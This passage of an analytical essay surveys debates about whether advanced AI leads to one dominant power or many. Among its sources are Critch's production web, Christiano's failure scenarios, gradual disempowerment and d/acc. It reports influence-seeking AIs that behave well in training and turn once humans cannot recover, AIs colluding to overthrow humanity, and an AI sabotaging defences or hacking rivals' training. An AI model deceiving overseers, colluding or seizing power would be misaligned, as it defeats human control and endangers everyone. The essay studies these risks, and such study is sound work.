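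Hanson supported his case with *The Future of Slavery*, a quick review of research on slavery. Hansen (2016) responded in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong and others were open to dispute. This makes the historical evidence weaker than the wage argument. Hanson readily granted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than modern workers. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognizably human.

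Hanson also thought that docility made little difference to most of the book, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson went through the same complaints and counted 63 percent.

Their disagreement affects the number of powers less than it seems to. If Caplan is right, ems hold no power of their own, but many different humans and companies own them and still compete. The world would become a singleton only if one owner got control of most of the ems.

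If ems are not docile, the humans who own so much of their world have reason to worry. Hanson hoped that ems would leave human property alone because they depend on the same courts and banks, much as workers today don't rob the retired. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That takes about 100 generations a year. With 25-year generations at a thousand times human speed there would be 40, and the chance would be

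1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup> ≈ 18%

or about 33 percent over two years. The 0.5 percent is invented, and the chance might be far lower while the courts and banks hold up. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and couldn't promise what would happen after the first year or two. If ems did seize human property, command would pass from human owners to the clans, which would still be many.

### After language models

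The 2018 revised edition of *The Age of Em* had four new sections and 18 percent more text, but Hanson kept the scenario. On a later episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he compared ems with language models and still described the present as a "dream time" before a return to subsistence living.

His assumption that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI has held up poorly. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. But language models learned to do much office work within a decade of the book's publication, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

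The wage argument would also apply to AIs that aren't brain emulations, as long as they could do the job, anyone could copy them cheaply, and several owners competed to supply them. A company with the only good model could keep its prices high, as could a clan that was the only one able to do a job.

Hanson's case against superorganisms is harder to apply to AIs built from scratch. In a post that he labelled wildly speculative, Beren Millidge (2026) argued that human organizations don't grow into a single "supermind" because communication and coordination are too difficult, and that both are much easier for AIs. A human brain is shut inside a skull and has to be self-sufficient. An em would inherit that design as a copy of a human brain, but engineers can let copies of an AI they design directly share what they learn.

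## Many competing AIs and a human loss of control

In Hanson's em economy, wages fall to the cost of running a worker, but humans can live well on their investments as long as courts and banks protect those investments. Other writers expect an economy of many competing AIs to leave humans with much less. In their scenarios, no single AI, company or government ever takes control, but humans gradually lose influence because at each step somebody gains by handing another decision to an AI.

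### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells one such story in several versions. In the first, competing technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including supervising people. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives too.

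Automated firms close deals faster, so they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic manufacturing come to meet all of one another's needs and buy nothing from outside the group, which Critch calls the *production web*. One member builds software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

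At first the public has little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition law doesn't help, because its test is whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be doing very well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

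Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. In another version, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of automated companies, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

Critch's fastest version takes about two years. A company releases free software for building automated organizations that negotiate deals and earn a digital currency. Within months these organizations are running anonymous news sites, making deals with mining and robotics companies, and giving away houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage regulation. Three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One is expanding faster than the others, but the three divide the planet and the space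 above it into sectors to avoid a fight. Each fortifies its own sector, and humans die out while power is still divided among the three.

### Replacing one company at a time

Critch thinks replacing any one participant wouldn't change the ending. He gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one friend to leave. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, robust because it recovers from disturbances and agent-agnostic because different agents can carry out the steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

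The different versions of the story are meant to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who automates first. Software replaces managers before engineers in one version and after them in another, and banks either automate themselves or get left behind. In each case, competition rewards whoever produces faster, so another firm fills any gap. Critch made the same point with an example about war, in which two countries threaten each other with total retaliation and a faulty detection system reports an attack. Everybody dies whether a computer launches the missiles or human officers do so on standing orders.

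These examples show that replacing one participant may not help, but they don't show that the process would survive replacing all of them. If every company's AI refused to endanger people, none of them would run the web. Critch accepts this and lists two natural remedies: giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, and reducing the competitive pressure.

The story also assumes that inefficient companies quickly lose to competitors. A reviewer who admired the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against automated firms. Slower competition would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't stop the process on its own.

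The production web isn't a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because a market isn't a decision-making agency. It is closer to the coordination problems he thought a singleton could solve. An agreement strong enough to hold back production everywhere would itself be close to a singleton.

### A whimper and a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways humans could lose control if researchers never learn to make AIs that try to do what people want.

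The slow loss of control comes from the difference between what people care about and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. An AI that learns by trial and error is very good at improving a number, and it could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Companies similarly raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors in these increasingly profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded.

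For a while, people notice these failures and choose better measures. As society gets more complicated, that job also becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they give it to AIs trained to improve yet another measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," human reasoning gradually loses control of events, and human values become one weak influence among many.

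In an interview for AXRP (2021), he explained why people couldn't reverse such a change later. Once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose undoing it.

The second failure is sudden. Training may produce some AIs that want influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. If people promote the AIs that seem most straightforward, they also reward those that are best at appearing that way. These AIs behave well as long as people could recover from a large failure of automated systems. Once people could no longer recover, the AIs have less reason to cooperate and more reason to secure their own position afterward.

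The trigger might be a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, the disruption pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, and those fail too. Backup systems provide little protection if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of ten systems has a one in ten chance of failing in a given crisis. All ten would fail together in one in ten billion crises if the failures were independent, but in one in ten if a single shared weakness caused them all.

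Afterwards, humans probably can't remove the several powerful AIs that remain. The same crisis gives each AI the same opportunity, so they don't need to have plotted together. Christiano also imagined a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

The slow failure can happen even if no AI wants power, but it requires people to keep trusting measures that are no longer very informative. The sudden failure requires AIs that hide their goals. It may also come with little warning, because a society that is good at catching small failures might never see a medium-sized one.

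### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI that seeks power. People keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting. But institutions also serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need influences institutions more than deliberate choices do, and that its influence is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

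In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AIs do the work, both links weaken. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the change. In one simple model, wages rise at first and collapse only when AI can do nearly every task, so a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence against a later collapse.

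Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and the same would be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Even dictators depend on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, but automated forces wouldn't refuse unless somebody had designed them to.

The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AIs also create and spread ideas, a harmful one can survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories about Sydney, and users could get unrelated models to imitate the character with a few lines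 of instructions. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that a pattern of behavior can spread from one AI to another through human culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more art and reach more people than before but have little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't get what they need to live because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials.

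*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of AI dangers, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent". Its diagram of the process follows the absolute version, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford necessities. The natural remedy is to guarantee everyone an income, but if the government pays it, people depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from the economy by making them more vulnerable to the state.

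Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other remedies. People might use the law to protect jobs, but companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising. A country that limits AI on its own may lose ground to one that doesn't. They therefore treat such limits mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

### Who holds power in 2040

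L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future 2025–2040* (2025) turns a similar idea into a detailed story. An important difference from Christiano's is that researchers learn to control AIs' goals in time.

AI takes over office work first, and robots take over most physical work by the mid-2030s. In America, a 2033 law stops robotics companies from selling most services directly to consumers, so that local people can own robots and sell the robots' work. But well-connected families soon control the licences. Nearly everyone in the European Union lives on state payments that they receive through a patronage system too complicated for humans to understand without AI. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. Some dictators no longer need their people and treat them appallingly, and North Korea lets much of its population starve.

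The robot workforce grows from the equivalent of about 1 billion people in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040. The United States and China are each afraid to slow down because the other might not. In 2037, they launch high-speed weapons at each other's uninhabited factories on Mars. Before the weapons arrive, the two sides' AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries, and the weapons fly past.

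At the end, two superpowers remain, and neither can overrule the other. Politicians, billionaires and officials in both nominally own or control the machines, but AIs make effectively all the decisions, even when their official job is to give advice. The human owners see their wealth rising, don't understand what is producing it, and have no reason to call a halt. In places such as the Sahara and Antarctica, AIs run huge masses of machinery with no human involvement.

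| What is counted | Critch's fastest story | Christiano's sudden breakdown | L Rudolf L, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that act | Three expanding organizations, among others | Many influence-seeking systems | Vast numbers, with goals that people chose |
| People or bodies that command them | None | None, though leaders may keep their titles | American and Chinese elites, on paper |
| Bodies that can enforce rules on everyone | None | None | None |

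Most people in L Rudolf L's story aren't heading for extinction. Governments would struggle to spend more than 1 percent of their resources on humans, but manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, so even 1 percent of it would be more than ten times the 2025 total. China's leaders promise to keep at least a billion Han Chinese people alive, free to have children and reasonably well off. The disempowerment is mostly relative, but it is absolute in the worst dictatorships.

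Replying to a reader, L Rudolf L said the superpowers' restraint came mainly from their leaders' pride, since the Americans see themselves as lovers of freedom and the Chinese as heirs to a great civilization. If those attitudes changed, ordinary people would have almost no way to resist.

Even when people control their AIs' goals, humans lose control of the future because the AIs' owners compete. Each owner can tell an AI what to do, but those whose instructions lead to faster growth end up with more machines, and the rest become irrelevant. Another reader asked why humans would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful, since an owner could ask an AI to explain what was happening and how to stop it.

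### If every AI serves its owner

Christiano had raised a similar question with Critch in a discussion under Critch's post. He argued that an AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would automate, trade and reinvest just as the production web does, but would also hand over the profits when the shareholders wanted them. He asked why, then, the shareholders never get anything back, and why such AIs wouldn't work as hard to save oxygen, if it were running out, as they do to build factories.

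Critch replied with an example in which an AI follows its instructions throughout. A company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board would like all the others to slow down too, but they can't agree on how, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

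Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and is exactly what alignment research is supposed to prevent. Part of this disagreement is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks that small imperfections can add up. If an AI gets each decision right with a probability of 0.9999, for example, the chance that it gets a million in a row right is

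0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>

or practically zero. But this is a disaster only if a single mistake is fatal and nobody can correct it. Another commenter suggested that the real question was how much the board's meetings cost. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, Critch's version is more persuasive. If correcting it takes a significant share of the human effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned to begin with.

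They also disagreed about whether owners who care about people would lose to owners who care only about growth. Christiano thought they would lose very slowly. As an added illustration, suppose that everybody earns the same return on investments, and that the average investor reinvests 99 percent of it. If an owner reinvests a share *s* while the economy grows by a factor of *G*, the owner's share of the world's wealth changes by a factor of

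*G*<sup>*s*/0.99 − 1</sup>

For growth of 10,000 times, this gives:

| Share of income reinvested | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300 times | 43% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |

Christiano estimated that an owner who reinvested 95 percent would lose about half their share, so on these assumptions he was too pessimistic. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy, so owners could pay for it and keep most of their influence. Owners who spent half their income would become a hundred times richer but almost irrelevant, much like the people in relative disempowerment.

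Critch thought growth-seekers could win faster than this. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but part of one becomes devoted to efficiency. Its companies grow so quickly that the rival culture copies them to keep up. The efficient parts of the two cultures then cooperate with each other better than the cultures do as wholes. Christiano asked why they would. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money by giving its methods to Chinese competitors, and that an American who cared about human values would want it to sell them anyway. Critch answered that companies that bargain faster would find deals that benefit them both, but he didn't give the kind of concrete example Christiano asked for.

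Carl Shulman, who wrote the paper on superorganisms, thought governments would step in. If AIs were honest with the people they worked for, they would warn the leaders of the United States and China that both were about to die. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats. There are few enough of them to bargain with each other, and they are large enough to pay for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

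Critch still gave at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would drive humanity extinct in this way during the century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. By 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues quote him, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result.

Shulman's argument is hard to answer when the threatened loss is extinction, which would require either a dishonest AI or a government remarkably reckless enough to ignore a clear warning that everybody will die. The argument is much weaker for L Rudolf L's ending. An honest AI would tell a billionaire owner that humans were losing the ability to steer the economy, but also that stopping would cost a fortune and help China, and many owners might choose to continue.

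### Why people might resist sooner

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans wouldn't notice and coordinate because money, political power and cultural influence can each be used to gain more of the others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, found this too one-sided because gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might slow the process. People form movements, go to war and change their minds, and they respond to what they think is happening as well as to what is happening. Just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, people who expect AI to take away their power may act long before it could. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a *social singularity*.

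Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist and explain why they might fail. Jedlička's stronger argument is that strikes, tax revolts and mutinies would be most effective early on, while most work still depended on humans, because they work only when employers and governments need people. If fear of AI provokes people to act while they still have that power, they might get rules that they could never win later, but if they wait until they are poorer or visibly powerless, they may have nothing left to withhold.

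Early resistance could also fail or make matters worse. Jedlička expects conflict to send events in different directions, but doesn't claim that all of them would be good. A government that feared both a foreign rival and its own workers might automate its army faster. L Rudolf L's story also has plenty of resistance, and some countries ban AI. The bans keep machines out of those countries, but the United States and China still divide the solar system between themselves.

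Readers of L Rudolf L objected instead that competition might never become intense enough to erode human values. An AI could copy its goals almost perfectly into each AI it built, and protecting those goals would use only a tiny part of its resources. A slightly faster rival would gain a little ground without wiping it out. L Rudolf L agreed this was a good point but replied that smarter competitors would also leave one another less room for waste. He could see arguments for both extremes: a future in which competition strips away everything that doesn't help AIs spread, and one in which the first values to take hold last forever.

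## Many AIs and a future humans can live with

In the stories by Critch, Christiano and L Rudolf L, many AIs compete and humans lose their influence because nobody can stop the competition. Other writers think a world of many AIs could last and still be tolerable for people. They have to explain both why no single AI wins and why the remaining AIs would leave room for humans, because a good explanation of the first may not explain the second.

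Few people have described in detail a future with many AIs that humans can live with. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technology, observed that most plausible scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon lean towards a single centre of power, partly because small developers have less time to catch up. In the happier scenarios, the government works closely with the AI companies or nationalizes them. In the others, a single AI escapes human control. The essay also suggested that people picture one centre because it seems safer, although it would leave the world with a single point of failure.

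### Why one AI may not pull ahead

Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* has the most careful argument that many AIs are more likely than one. To become a singleton, an AI has to double its capability several times before its nearest competitor catches up. Training a new model now takes about three to six months, so an AI with a lead of a few months could complete at most one round of improvement. Yudkowsky's early work assumed that an AI could think about as fast as a processor runs, billions of steps a second, but today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second. Building more chips and power plants also takes months or years, however clever the AI is.

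Millidge also suspected that intelligence brings diminishing returns. Developers have to keep multiplying the resources they put into training to get the same reduction in a model's errors. As an added illustration, suppose one AI starts three months ahead of another, and each begins at a pace that would double its capability in three months if it held steady. What happens to the gap depends on how much a smarter AI speeds up its own improvement:

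| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Five months later |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of capability | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Capability | 2 times | 2 times |
| Capability to the power of 1.5 | 2.3 times | 31 times |

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the lower two rows in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the worst case was a sudden discovery that let its finder make all the other discoveries first. Millidge thought the evidence weakly favoured the top row, but nobody has observed an AI improving itself in this way. He also allowed that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around its model much faster than the model itself.

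The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power within months. Millidge thought that winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take too long. A biological attack on rival developers might be ready in weeks or months, but the rivals' AIs would be nearly as good and might find a cure. Hacking worried him most, since the leader could delete a rival's model or quietly plant bugs in its training.

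Even without a takeover, a small lead could compound until the leader had no serious rivals. Millidge responded by comparing this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the largest empire usually keeps pulling ahead of computer opponents. Human opponents anticipate this and unite against the leader, and the players often end up in two alliances of nearly equal strength. Similarly, if an AI were twice as strong as each of three rivals, their combined strength would still exceed its own by three to two. But the rivals would have to notice the threat in time and stay independent.

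It also does very little for humans, who would add almost nothing to an alliance's strength. Millidge himself suggested that the AIs might end their stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. He left how humans would keep a place to later posts. His one partial answer was that if most AIs are aligned and attack is no easier than defence, they could contain a rogue AI much as society contains criminals.

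Millidge pointed out that safeguards that stop a misaligned AI from seizing power would also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. Anyone who fears a singleton also has a reason to race rather than slow down, even without hope of winning, because a close second makes it harder for the winner to dominate.

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be the kind of thing that could take over. He described *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that together could do practically any task. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is a simple example. The agents in most takeover stories instead pursue open-ended goals indefinitely.

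These services could still improve very quickly, because developing new services is itself a service. AI research consists of tasks, and AI systems could take over more and more of them while people decided what to build. The feedback that Yudkowsky expected inside one mind would happen across a whole industry. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it. He expected the world to have superintelligent services before anyone could easily build an agent that rewrites itself. Such an agent would then offer its owner little new, and people would have superintelligent help in dealing with it.

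If Drexler is right, the powers to count are the people and organizations that give AIs their orders, not the AIs themselves, which are services such as translation. He also argued that competition gives these people and organizations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, which contradicts Critch's story about the board that stops meeting its automated chief executive. The dispute is partly about speed. A board can set goals once a year without losing customers, but it may lose them if it reviews every large deal, and enough large deals can add up to a strategy.

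Drexler responded to the danger of AIs bargaining with one another by arguing that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems is "fragile and easily disrupted." This is easier to believe of services, because a system that by definition finishes its task and stops won't be around to collect its share of a bargain. Its users can also have competing systems check its work. But this protection disappears if services that work together start to behave like an agent, and Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He also acknowledged that services could empower bad actors and help them build dangerous agents, and claimed only that his approach would make such agents easier to handle.

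Drexler argued that general agents offer "no compelling value". AI companies have since built them, and customers pay for agents that can carry out long projects and write their own tools. This counts against his forecast that AI would take the form of services. But he meant services partly as a recommendation, and developers could still choose to split dangerous work into bounded tasks.

### Spreading the defences

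In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, without giving central authorities more power. His approach accepts that powerful agents may exist and tries to make everyone else hard to kill. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*. He left aside the scenario's dates and whether its AIs would be misaligned, and objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay about where they were. Yet even in the race ending, the same world can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response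 to AI 2027* and argued with it in the comments.

The race ending kills nearly everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons, so Buterin started there. He guessed that better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system could cut it by half as much again:

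4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer and the outbreak would die out. But a weapon designed to spread unnoticed might evade the tests. Without the tests, the cut is only sixfold, each case leads to two or three more, and the disease keeps spreading. Buterin's plan therefore depends heavily on machines that can detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment.

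He argued that the outcome of hacking depends on who has the best tools for finding bugs. If only the attacker has them, the attacker wins for a while, but once everyone has them, developers can find the flaws before releasing their software, and critical systems could eventually have almost none. He wanted people to defend themselves against a brilliantly persuasive AI with a loyal AI of their own that is only slightly less brilliant. He thought it might be enough to give one to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

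All this works only if the leading AI doesn't control every country's or city's physical security, can't hack all their defences at once, and doesn't persuade people that defences are unnecessary. Buterin thought a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world, though he didn't promise a clean human victory. He therefore favoured spreading AI technology widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and considered hostility to open-source AI riskier than many safety advocates do. He still wanted to slow superintelligence down, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware.

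### Whether defence can keep up

Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He mainly asked who would build the defences. He imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, although the race ending doesn't describe this. With those competitors gone and DeepCent's AI also misaligned, there may by then be no second-strongest AI that anyone can trust. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a careful company by more than that.

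Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought a short delay mattered less. If the leader takes three years to roll out robots and factories, for example, a defender who starts six months later will have done five sixths of the same work when the leader finishes. His argument is strong for a struggle that depends on factories, but weaker for one that software can decide in a week. It is also a reason to keep several AGI projects going, because merging them would remove the runner-up.

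A misaligned leading AI could also sabotage the defences. Kokotajlo imagined it funding many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking the AI and human experts to list the 50 most promising projects separately. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted this would be enough, because employees would struggle to agree whether the AI was evil or just had different priorities. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

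Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect defences to arrive in time. Chatbots had already fed some users' delusions, and he wondered where the AI was that could talk those people out of them, and why nobody had built it first. Biological defence gives his complaint some support. The American government's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency that develops medical countermeasures by about 36 percent. Attackers may also need only one success. *AI 2027* has a dozen biological weapons, and if defences had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each one, they would stop all twelve only

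0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 54%

of the time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends physical checkpoints, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, which may hold up better than training AIs to refuse dangerous requests. That fits Buterin's approach, though it needs governments to make the rules.

A country can survive an attack and still lose power. Kokotajlo pointed out that France could have a power grid no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China. He also thought Buterin relied too much on protection, since police deal with murder by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour.

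Buterin didn't answer these objections in the discussion. Kokotajlo had challenged him to write a short alternative to *AI 2027*, running to about 2035, in which defences stop AIs that leaders already trust. Kokotajlo predicted that anyone who tried would get stuck on when and how people built those defences.

### If the AIs bargain with one another

Buterin's plan needs at least one capable AI on humanity's side. Lukas Finnveden, another author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that if every superintelligence is misaligned, the AIs will probably work together to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to do in Veld's story. Adding more companies might not help much. AI safety researcher Abram Demski noted that even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. In an interview that Rodriguez published, Kokotajlo said that with one to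 five leading companies, each running a million copies of its few best models, "basically 10 minds" would make almost every decision.

One reader thought an AI might do better by betraying the others. If three AIs would each get a third of the universe by overthrowing humanity, one of them might prefer to help humans in return for 80 percent. Another reader answered that people couldn't enforce or even check such a deal, because a superintelligence could tamper with any tool it gave them for the purpose.

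Davidson was more hopeful. He argued that an informer has to expose only one plot, and that humans can offer contracts under laws they mean to keep, whereas AIs planning a coup have to trust partners who are lying and breaking the law. An AI that values each extra galaxy less than the last might also settle for a small share. Finnveden agreed that a small share could win over such an AI, but not one that always wants more. He gave less than even odds that humans would make a generous offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. He also expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some power after the coup, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises.

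Davidson granted that superintelligences would probably become competent enough to find useful deals, but that humans might not. His argument gives humans a reason to set up ways of paying AIs that report a plot, and to do so early, while people can still judge whether a report is true.

### Two pathways to 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025), by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, turns both approaches into scenarios that run to 2035. One follows d/acc, with Buterin among the contributors. In the other, *tool AI*, developers build powerful systems that are narrow or have little autonomy, and these provide many of the benefits people hope for from AGI. Petrini and Erkers offer the scenarios for testing ideas, not as predictions.

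The d/acc pathway spreads power partly through infrastructure. Small electricity networks earn money by storing electricity for the main grid and can disconnect from it when it fails, and local farms provide a minimum supply of food. A reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement objected that batteries are too expensive to store several days of electricity and that indoor farms waste energy. Petrini and Erkers acknowledge that rich communities could afford robust backups while poorer ones stayed vulnerable. Such a world has many centres of power, but some would be much easier to attack than others. Local electricity and food would help a town get through a cyberattack, but relying on them doesn't address Kokotajlo's point about the robot army.

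Tool AI deals with bargaining in much the same way as Drexler's services, since a system with no lasting goals has nothing to bargain for. But someone has to stop everyone else from building agents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and contributed to this pathway, wants to "close the Gates" to uncontrollable AGI (Keep The Future Human, *Engineering the future*) and create the institutions needed to govern other kinds of AI. On an institute podcast in 2026, he called for legal liability, limits on access, outside safeguards and international cooperation. If those rules covered the whole world and nobody could break them, the body enforcing them would be close to a singleton, even if thousands of companies sold tools under it.

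Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred tool AI, at least for the near term. The same reader had found little support for permanently banning AI agents, which got one of 39 votes in a survey on the EA Forum. One of the project's authors replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage that would let people build AGI later, when they were better prepared. In that case, tool AI would postpone the contest between one power and many, and whoever enforced the ban on agents would have a large say in how the contest resumed.

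## How science fiction settles the number of superintelligences

Decades before forecasters took up the question, novelists were choosing between one machine mind and many. Their choices are poor evidence about the future, because an ending only has to be convincing for the length of a story. But the number of minds largely determines what the human characters can still do, and some of the plot devices novelists used to reduce that number to one reappear in the forecasts.

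### Enemy machines that join

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. The two begin with simple arithmetic and quickly move beyond any mathematics humans know. The governments cut the connection but restore it after the machines launch missiles, and from then on the two machines act as one.

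In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the machines merge into one that controls all the missiles, and people can only obey it or plot in secret. American and Soviet officials, former enemies, secretly work together to replace the triggers in their missiles with duds, but Colossus finds out and detonates two warheads in their silos. Forbin, whom Colossus watches day and night, persuades it that he needs some nights alone with a lover, and uses them to exchange messages with his colleagues. If the machines had stayed rivals, the governments might have played one against the other.

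In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China each build an underground computer to manage a world war too complicated for people. One of the computers, which calls itself AM, becomes conscious, links itself to the others and kills everyone except five people. It keeps them alive and tortures them for more than a century because it hates its makers. There is no rival machine that might help them, and they have nothing to offer that AM could use. Their only escape is death, which the narrator manages to give his companions but not himself.

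In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), one family's company owns both of the AIs that merge, and an international police force stops AIs from becoming too intelligent. One of the company's founders gave the first AI, Wintermute, a drive to join with the second. Wintermute can't do this alone, so it hires a hacker and a bodyguard to break the restrictions that prevent it. The merger comes at the end of the novel, after a heist in which the humans don't know what they are stealing or for whom. Afterwards the hacker asks the new mind whether it runs the world now, and it tells him that things aren't different. It may have a decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't use it to rule. It has already found another mind like itself near Alpha Centauri and seems more interested in that one than in people.

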